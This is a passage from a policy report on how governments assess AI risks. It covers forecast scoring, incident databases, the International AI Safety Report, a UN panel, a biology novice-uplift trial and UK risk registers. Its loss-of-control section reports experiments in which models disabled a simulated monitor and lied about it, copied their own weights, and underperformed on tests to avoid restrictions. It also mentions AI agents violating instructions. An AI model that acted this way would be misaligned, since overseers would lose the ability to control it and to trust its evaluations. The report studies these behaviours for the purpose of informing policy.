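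A good score on one claim is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who had put the chance of full automation at 1% would have scored 0.0001, much better than the government, but might still have been far too confident. Even if 30% was the correct probability, the 30% forecast had a 30% chance of scoring 0.49.

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Five of the eight claims have probabilities, and in all five the outcome the government thought more likely occurred. If its probabilities were accurate and the claims independent, the chance of that was about 42% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.975 × 0.70 × 0.85). If each call had only a 70% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right would still be about 17%. If the government was too cautious and each call really had a 99% chance of being right, it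 would be 95%. All three explanations remain plausible.

The five claims are not independent. The judgements about fraud and abuse images come from one sentence in Annex B, and both depended on criminals adopting the same technology. Even 20 independent forecasts that each gave an event a 30% chance would be a weak test, because about six of the events should happen but any number from two to ten would be unsurprising. Choosing a different eight claims could also give a different record.

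### Harms that Annex B missed

Scoring a paper's forecasts does not penalize it for harms it left out. Annex B does not mention emotional dependence on chatbots, or chatbots that encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. By the end of 2025, these harms had become one of the most prominent public concerns about AI. In the United States, the mother of a 14-year-old sued Character.AI in 2024, and the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. Both families alleged that a chatbot had contributed to their son's suicide.

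These were allegations, and cause is hard to prove when a person was already in distress, but many people are potentially exposed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT made their distress worse or better.

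Annex B included "insecure use and misuse", but mainly by organisations that built AI into their systems. The chatbot cases also fall outside its definition of a threat, which requires intent, because they can occur without anyone intending harm. Annex B also contains a general warning about unanticipated risks, but this gave officials no reason to examine teenagers' use of chatbots.

### Incident databases

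Incident databases are the obvious place to look for harms that forecasters missed. Two of the best known rely mainly on the press. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts reports from the public, most of them news stories. Its editors review these and group those about the same event into one numbered incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a more automated monitor. Its software scans news articles each day, selects those that seem to describe actual or potential harm from AI, and groups stories about the same event.

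The AI Incident Database groups 34 reports on GTG-1002 under a single entry, incident 1263, so the campaign counts once. The number of reports measures press attention rather than harm or certainty. Articles that doubt the story also add to the total, such as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

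Press stories can also get basic facts wrong. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said the group targeted about 30 and breached a handful.

Databases built from news also miss most covert misuse, because successful espionage goes unreported and many companies prefer not to disclose thefts. GTG-1002 became public because the attackers used a commercial model whose developer was monitoring its use. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected Chinese state hackers to use a private model instead. Anthropic and Google can't see attackers who do. Google's investigators reported in early 2026 that they had not yet seen evidence of criminals using advertised autonomous agents in real operations, but they also see only part of what criminals do.

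Press-based databases miss common harms for a different reason. The FBI received over 22,000 AI-related complaints in one year and the IWF assessed 8,029 AI images and videos, yet few of the individual cases would make the news. A rising count in such a database could mean more harm, more AI use or more journalists writing about AI.

No incident database can test forecasts of rare catastrophes over only two years. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, two years would pass without one 98% of the time (0.99²). If the annual chance were 10%, two years would still pass without one 81% of the time (0.90²). The absence of a catastrophe in 2024 and 2025 therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.2, which would hardly change the mind of anyone with good reasons for the higher one.

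## Reviews of the scientific literature: the International AI Safety Report

When incident records are inconclusive about a danger, governments can also turn to published research. The largest review of that research is the *International AI Safety Report*. It assesses how well existing studies support claims about AI's risks, but does not estimate the probability of each harm.

### Who writes it and who checks it

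More than 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisory panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on a full draft. The company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which make many of the models the report covers. The writers decided which comments to act on. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, ran the secretariat.

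The contributors hold very different views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the study of 78 election deepfakes and is sceptical of many such warnings. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, so the text often describes disputes without settling them.

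An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the advisory panel for the first two editions. Bengio and colleagues do not include the United States in their list of countries for 2026.

### What a synthesis can and cannot do

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes what its writers look for in a source. The work should be original, discuss objections in good faith, describe its methods and admit their limits. Some sources have not been peer reviewed because the field moves too quickly.

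The main benefit of a synthesis is that readers don't have to rely on one striking result. On persuasion, for example, the International AI Safety Report compares seven experiments that ranged from 108 to 76,977 participants. Readers can't simply average the results, because the experiments measured different things, from belief in conspiracy theories to errors at work.

A synthesis also inherits the weaknesses of its sources. In their section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues write that one AI developer reported that 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion was automated. The figure matches Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, which outsiders could not verify. In the section's opening summary, they state without attribution that people intervened only at critical points. An official who reads only the summary would not learn that the claim came from a company.

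The International AI Safety Report cites some probabilities, but they concern the pace of AI progress. In one pilot study, researchers asked whether six years of AI advances could happen in two, within the next few years. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. The report gives no such figures for a major cyberattack or an engineered pandemic, so it can't be used to fill in the probability column of a risk table.

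### The editions compared

A yearly report on AI goes out of date quickly. Writing on the January 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced test results for its new o3 model before the report came out. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, added a note about these results, which included a breakthrough in abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. Two shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025, between the full reports.

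| Publication | Scope | Risk domains, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | General-purpose AI; 75 experts | *Misuse:* fake content, disinformation, cyber offence, dual-use science. *Malfunctions:* product failures, bias, loss of control. *Systemic:* jobs, global AI divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright |
| First full report, January 2025 | General-purpose AI; 96 experts | The same 13 domains, with "dual-use science" renamed "biological and chemical attacks", plus a section on open models |
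| First Key Update, October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk | No full survey of domains |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management | No full survey of domains |
| Second full report, February 2026 | "Emerging risks" only; over 100 experts | *Misuse:* AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks. *Malfunctions:* reliability, loss of control. *Systemic:* jobs, human autonomy |

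### Fake content and crime

The first misuse domain, harm to individuals through fake content, had the best evidence from the start. In May 2024 Bengio called this harm relatively well documented. The 2026 heading, "AI-generated content and criminal activity", is broader. The main change since January 2025 is that people find the fakes harder to spot. In one study, participants mistook text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for a person's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

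The International AI Safety Report finds clear evidence that the harm occurs but is much less certain how common it is. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Most other evidence comes from incident databases, which partly reflect press attention.

### Manipulation

The second domain has changed its name with each edition, from "Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion" to "Manipulation of public opinion" and then to "Influence and manipulation". Research has shifted in the same direction. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent work is less about broadcasting falsehoods and more about chatbots that flatter users or exploit their emotions.

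The laboratory evidence that AI can persuade people is fairly strong. In an experiment with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda increased agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 points for real covert propaganda written by humans. In another study, models trained with ten times more computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive.

Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation with AI outside the laboratory as documented but not yet widespread. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and that people who encounter competing views may be harder to persuade. This is consistent with the record of the 2024 elections.

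### Cyberattacks

In May 2024 Bengio found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. But by February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using AI in their cyber operations. Since the previous edition, AI systems had improved at finding software flaws, and developers were reporting more attempts at misuse. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software.

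Skill in a contest does not reliably transfer to a real attack. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

The International AI Safety Report found that attackers had adopted AI, but it could not determine whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or severe overall. Although the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups rose by 92.7%, the report judged AI's contribution to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. An increase in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection by defenders.

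### Biological and chemical weapons

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons has grown too, though almost all of it comes from tests. In 2024 Bengio reported no strong evidence that current systems posed this risk, and the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped more than the internet did. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and a trial in which AI without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon.

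That trial came from Anthropic, which sells the models. Earlier trials had found little or no uplift, but they were small and used weaker models. Independent researchers would struggle to settle the question because realistic weapons work could break national security laws or international treaties.

Since January 2025 several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have added safeguards to new models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, though neither company had established that they would. OpenAI called its step precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence.

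Specialised biological AI tools are a separate concern. Researchers have used one to design a modified virus from scratch, although the virus infects only bacteria. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Experts disagree about how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would hinder someone with these tools.

### What the chapter order reflects

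The International AI Safety Report does not appear to list risks in order of danger. It covers fake images before biological weapons and chatbot errors before loss of control, and its four misuse domains have kept the same order in every full edition. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe.

The strength of the evidence, at least in 2024, explains the order better. In the interim report, Bengio wrote that misuse ranged from "relatively well-evidenced" kinds, such as scams, to kinds that some experts expected in the coming years. Fake content came first and weapons last. Among malfunctions, product failures and bias likewise came before loss of control.

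This explanation fits the 2026 report less well. That report had stronger evidence of real use for cyberattacks than for manipulation, but it still listed manipulation second, before cyberattacks. The pattern also doesn't hold across the whole chapter, because invented legal citations come after biological weapons even though they have already appeared in court filings. The chapter groups risks by cause, starting with deliberate misuse, then system failures, then the effects of widespread use. The order within the groups still mostly reflects the evidence as it stood in 2024.

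Page counts are no better a guide to how the report ranks risks. In the January 2025 edition, the longest risk section was on the environment, at 11 pages, followed by loss of control at 10, but the edition a year later had no section on the environment.

### The wording on loss of control

The International AI Safety Report's position on loss of control has changed less than its wording suggests. In May 2024, Bengio reported "broad consensus" that AI systems of the time could not pose this risk, but disagreement about whether and when later systems might, and about how hard it would be to prevent. The 2025 wording described wide disagreement among experts, while the February 2026 wording stated flatly that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. The disagreement was about future systems, however, and Bengio and colleagues still found in 2026 that expert opinion on the likelihood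 "varies greatly".

The new evidence concerns the capabilities that would make loss of control possible. Bengio and colleagues give much the same conditions for loss of control as the UK government did in 2023: the system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it could do serious damage.

Laboratory studies have produced simple examples of the first two. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Loss of control would require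 many such skills to work together for long periods outside a laboratory.

The report's reassuring conclusion about current systems has stayed the same since 2024, but it depends heavily on capability tests, which have become less reliable. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would restrict their use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

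The section on loss of control also uses only evidence published before December 2025, so its findings may not apply to models released since. It covers only AI systems that actively undermine control, which excludes the slower route to losing control that the UK government described in 2023, in which people gradually hand over important decisions. The International AI Safety Report covers part of that route under human autonomy, where it discusses people's tendency to trust AI output without checking it.

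### The narrower scope of 2026

The 2026 edition has eight risk sections, down from 13. It drops the separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, the global AI divide and market concentration, and adds one on human autonomy.

In his foreword, Bengio gave two reasons for narrowing the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that careful analysis of these risks is especially valuable because uncertainty about them is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a new United Nations panel. Critics who want more attention to present harms disagree with the narrower focus.

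A risk can count as "emerging" even if the harm has already begun. The report still covers deepfake pornography, which already harms people, but no longer covers bias, which Bengio had called a well-evidenced problem in 2024.

The cuts also raised misuse's share of the risk chapter from 27% to 50%. Misuse takes up 26 pages in both full editions, but the chapter shrank from 96 pages to 52. The writers had mostly removed other subjects, so the larger share does not mean that scientists had become twice as worried about misuse.

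### The OECD's priorities and scenarios

The OECD's *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024) goes further than the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* in prioritising risks. It draws on an expert group to name ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, manipulation and fraud that damage democracy, concentration of power, accidents in critical systems, and greater inequality. The list combines security threats with economic and political harms that the *International AI Safety Report* mostly leaves out. It reflects expert judgement about which risks deserve attention and does not measure each one.

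The OECD also produced four scenarios for AI progress, which the 2026 edition includes. By 2030, progress could stall, slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. If it continues at its recent pace, AI systems would be able to complete many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, they would match or surpass people at cognitive work in general. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but assigns them no probabilities.

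The scenarios matter for loss of control, which would probably require AI to work alone for long periods. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best agents could complete software tasks that take people about 2.5 hours, with a 50% success rate, and that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months. Reaching tasks that take a working month of 160 hours would require six more doublings, or three and a half years at that rate. The United Nations panel later cited a doubling time of four to seven months, and at four months the six doublings would take two years.

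At either pace, AI agents would be able to complete month-long software tasks before 2030, which is near-term by the usual five-year standard. But this projection assumes that the trend continues, and it requires agents to succeed only half the time. At an 80% success rate, agents in 2025 could complete only tasks of 20 to 30 minutes. Even an agent that could complete month-long tasks would meet only part of the first condition for loss of control.

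### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

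The panel restored some of the subjects that Bengio's team had dropped. Its seven domains include AI's benefits, human rights, child safety and economic effects. Security comes fourth and shares a heading with the environment. Cyberattacks and biological misuse have no domain of their own, so catastrophe risks are hard to find in the list of contents.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that it focuses on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, so inclusion is a stronger sign of priority here than in Bengio's other report. Its executive summary starts with documented harms, including AI-made child sexual abuse material, deaths linked to chatbots, and criminals' AI-assisted cyberattacks. It then turns to future dangers that "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", including novices who use AI for malicious purposes, from fraud to biotechnology, and highly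 autonomous systems that nobody can reliably control.

In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports growing evidence that AI agents already violate instructions. It does not repeat the February statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Both can be true, because an agent can violate instructions without escaping human control. But a minister who read only the two summaries could easily conclude that the danger had become much more immediate in five months.

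Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Such a rule favours documented harms, yet the panel still included the control problem. On that problem, it agreed only that science can't guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, a limited claim that someone who considers a catastrophe very unlikely could accept.

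Governments should also be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, because Bengio leads both and at least four other members of the UN panel have worked on the *International AI Safety Report* as writers or advisers.

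## How much evidence a risk needs before governments act on it

A government that has read every assessment still has to decide how much proof it wants before it acts. Bengio and colleagues base their account of this choice, the evidence dilemma, on four premises:

- AI capabilities change quickly. In about a year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes of a person's work to about half an hour. A major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.
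- Evidence of harm arrives slowly. Tests before release are a poor guide to how people will use a model, and developers keep much of what they know private.
- Early action can entrench bad measures. Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, so these rules may miss capable models.
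- Late action can leave society exposed. A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, for example.

It makes most sense for governments to wait when waiting will bring better evidence and the harm in the meantime is bearable. This is mostly true of fraud, because victims file complaints and a government can tighten its rules the following year. It isn't true of an engineered pandemic, because the first conclusive evidence might be the pandemic itself.

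Governments also need less evidence to justify a safeguard when the potential damage is greater. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would have a 50% chance of preventing a disaster. Its expected benefit is the probability of the disaster × 0.5 × the damage. The safeguard is worth its cost only if that probability is above 20% when the damage would be $1 billion, but the threshold falls to 0.2% when the damage would be $100 billion.

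Multiplying a risk's probability by the damage it would cause favours early action against catastrophes. But the probabilities of catastrophes are the hardest to estimate, and a large enough damage figure would justify almost any measure.

### Four standards of proof

The evidence for an AI risk can meet four standards. Documented harm means the harm has already happened. Demonstrated capability means a model has performed the dangerous task, or a close substitute, in a test. Inability to rule out a capability means no one can conclude with confidence from the tests that the model lacks it. Theoretical argument relies on reasoning about what future systems or their users might do.

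The table applies these standards to three risks. Its entries on cyberattacks and loss of control use evidence published before December 2025, so they leave out the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

| Standard | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented harm | Yes, though AI's effect on the total number of attacks is unknown | No known AI-enabled attack | No known case |
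| Demonstrated capability | Yes, in contests and real intrusions | Strong on written tests, uncertain in the laboratory | Simple examples in experiments |
| Inability to rule out | Hardly needed, given the stronger evidence | The basis for new safeguards in 2025 | Disputed, because models sometimes recognise tests |
| Theoretical argument | Attackers could plant hidden goals in a model during its development | AI agents could run specialist design tools for a novice | A system with unintended goals could resist shutdown |

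Acting whenever a capability can't be ruled out shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to show that the model is safe enough. This approach also depends heavily on the quality of the tests. Crude tests may leave a developer unable to rule out anything, while tests that are too easy to fail may lead it to rule out capabilities the model has.

Loss of control is hard to judge by this standard. Bengio and colleagues judged current systems incapable of it, but they relied on tests that can miss dangerous capabilities, so a sceptic could say that nobody has ruled it out either. Whether it belongs in the same category as biological weapons therefore depends on how much one trusts the tests.

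### The "could not rule out" decisions of 2025

The biological safeguards that developers added in 2025 show how this standard works in practice. Bengio and colleagues describe three decisions:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had reached the relevant threshold.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as highly capable in biology and activated the matching safeguards for the first time.
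- Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

The safeguards included filters that check users' questions and the model's answers.

No AI-enabled biological attack had occurred by February 2026, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Biological attacks of any kind are rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, so most people with the skill to carry one out evidently don't want to.

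This record is more reassuring about experts than about everyone else. The fear is that AI will teach people who already want to carry out an attack how to do it. AI could also help with parts of an attack that laboratory tests don't cover. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 14 people with it on the Tokyo subway. Transformer reported that the cult could have killed hundreds if it had worked out how to disperse the chemical properly.

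A filter is also a fairly modest response. It can block legitimate research, but a company can loosen it if better evidence shows the danger was exaggerated. Weak evidence is therefore easier to accept as grounds for a filter than for a permanent ban.

Companies made these decisions, but governments have since spent money on the same concern. By November 2026 the UK had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab's two aims are to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research. The medical research would give the spending some value even if the danger turned out to be small.

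### A randomised trial with 153 novices

Written tests can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no relevant laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and AI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

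Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that researchers commonly use as a tool. Together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

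Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show that AI hindered participants. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

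Other results favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 means no effect, so the data are compatible with a somewhat lower success rate, no effect, or more than double the success rate. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

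What a government should conclude from the trial depends largely on the standard of evidence it uses. The trial did not show that AI helps novices complete the core sequence, but it did not rule out meaningful help either, because the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is reasonable if "large" means considerably more than double.

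The study's conditions could bias its estimate in either direction. Participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But a determined attacker might spend longer than eight weeks, get better at using AI, or find a collaborator. Hong and colleagues warned that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

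### What the trial implies for newer models

New models became available to participants during the trial, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, and the results did not appear until the following February. Even a well-run study was therefore partly out of date when officials could read it, which is a small-scale example of the evidence dilemma.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a very different result for work on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

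In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found a cause for the gap between the two studies other than the novices' lack of tacit knowledge. They and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory trial, examining the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing the physical work.

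The physical work was probably less of a barrier than the original analysis suggested. That analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, which puts the success rate at 41%. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, in which case 41% would be too high for the whole group.

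The AI models in the trial had often given bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues expected that a new trial could find greater uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and answered badly written questions better.

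Newer models still make serious planning errors. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete DNA assembly experiments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, scored 30.6% overall. Even with ten attempts per task, it failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol development tasks. Its failed plans typically looked complete and well reasoned, and spotting the mistakes required already understanding the experiment, so a novice would struggle to do it.

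These findings are compatible, because choosing from a fixed set of DNA pieces is much easier than planning an entire experiment. Real misuse might not require a difficult experiment. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for their doubt that inexperience is a barrier, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells.

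The evidence as a whole suggests that the 1.42 estimate is more likely too low than too high for 2026 models. The size of the error is unknown, and only another laboratory trial could measure it well, though that trial's estimate would have the same problem when applied to later models.

### The debate over evidence-based AI policy

Many people who oppose early regulation say that AI policy should be evidence-based. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that demanding too much of it can prevent governments from ever getting it.

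The existing evidence may be biased for several reasons. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many researchers work for technology companies or receive funding from them. A record of safety can also mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986.

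Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows that such calls can be insincere, but it doesn't show that the calls about AI are. Both industries' dangers also turned out to be real, and a fair test would include false alarms, where people who asked for more evidence were right.

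Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, such as whether they may release a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

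"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process measures that would generate evidence, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while the UK and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute.

The distinction between process rules and substantive ones weakens the evidence dilemma considerably, since a badly designed registration rule does little harm beyond extra paperwork. Independent risk assessments cost much more. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to practices of this kind, but that doesn't address the cost to smaller developers. Even with better information, a government still has to decide when to move from process rules to substantive ones.

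In 2024 the main opponents of Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the same article also called for a registry, model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, all of which would produce evidence. They object that it gave regulators no particular role in these measures and that its milestones were too vague. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether governments should make developers supply the evidence.

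Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate predictions. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. He complains that the debate still rests on research questions and hypotheticals.

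Their concern is reasonable, particularly when governments act because nobody could rule out a danger. No test can prove that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, so a precaution adopted on that basis could last forever. One remedy is to state in advance what result would end it, such as a large laboratory trial showing that the model provides no more than a small uplift.

But direct evidence is harder to obtain for catastrophes. Marginal risk, in Casado's sense, can be measured for fraud because AI-assisted cases already exist. For a pandemic, a government would have to rely on substitutes such as the trial with 153 novices, and accept that they will never be conclusive.

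Opponents of regulation also cite a lack of evidence when arguing against action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote the policy adviser Jacob Helberg, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Requiring strong evidence therefore doesn't automatically lead governments to prioritise present harms over future catastrophes.

In 2024 the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues opposed a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. A group of experts he had convened published its report in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53. The new law mainly regulates process. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents,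 but it does not specify what evidence would justify stopping a model's release.

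## Scored scenarios: AI in national risk registers

Many countries publish a national risk register containing their emergency planners' estimates, which are often based on thin evidence. British officials have named AI in theirs since 2023 but have not published a score for it.

### How officials score a scenario

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) covers 89 risks, from wildfires to assassinations. Officials scored each risk's reasonable worst case for likelihood and impact.

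The likelihood score reflects the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within two years for attacks, or within five years for other risks. Officials estimate the chance of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then convert the result into a percentage.

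Officials score impact by rating the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions and combining the ratings. The table gives the likelihood bands and two of the impact measures.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
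| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A rare event can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The two scores set a risk's position on the risk matrix, a chart of 25 squares. Officials also rate their confidence in each score and publish a range. The July 2026 edition adds the failure of widely used digital systems as a new risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its likelihood as 1% to over 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic, a range that covers nine of the 25 squares.

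The likelihood scale suits rare events because it has four bands below 25% and only one above. Anything above 25% scores 5, whether intelligence analysts would call it "unlikely" or "almost certain", so the government's 2023 forecasts about fully automated hacking (25–35%) and AI-assisted fraud (80–90%) would both score 5. The narrower bands for low probabilities help with catastrophes only if someone can estimate their probability to within a factor of about five.

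### A cyberattack on the electricity network

One scenario in the 2025 edition begins with a cyberattack on a critical electricity system in winter, when demand is high. The network that carries power across Great Britain fails completely. Everyone without a backup generator loses mains power at once. The failure spreads to phones, the internet, water, sewage, fuel and gas, and some people die. Engineers reconnect small areas within hours and build a stable "skeletal network" within days. Full restoration takes up to a week, though damage could keep some critical services out of action for months.

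Great Britain has never had a nationwide power cut. The UK government noted that similar failures abroad had resulted from natural hazards, not cyberattacks.

The published scores for this scenario are 3 for impact, meaning at most 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds in costs, and 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5–25% chance over two years. Both scores look wrong because the same edition gives an accidental failure of the same network an impact of 5 and a likelihood of only 1–5% over five years.

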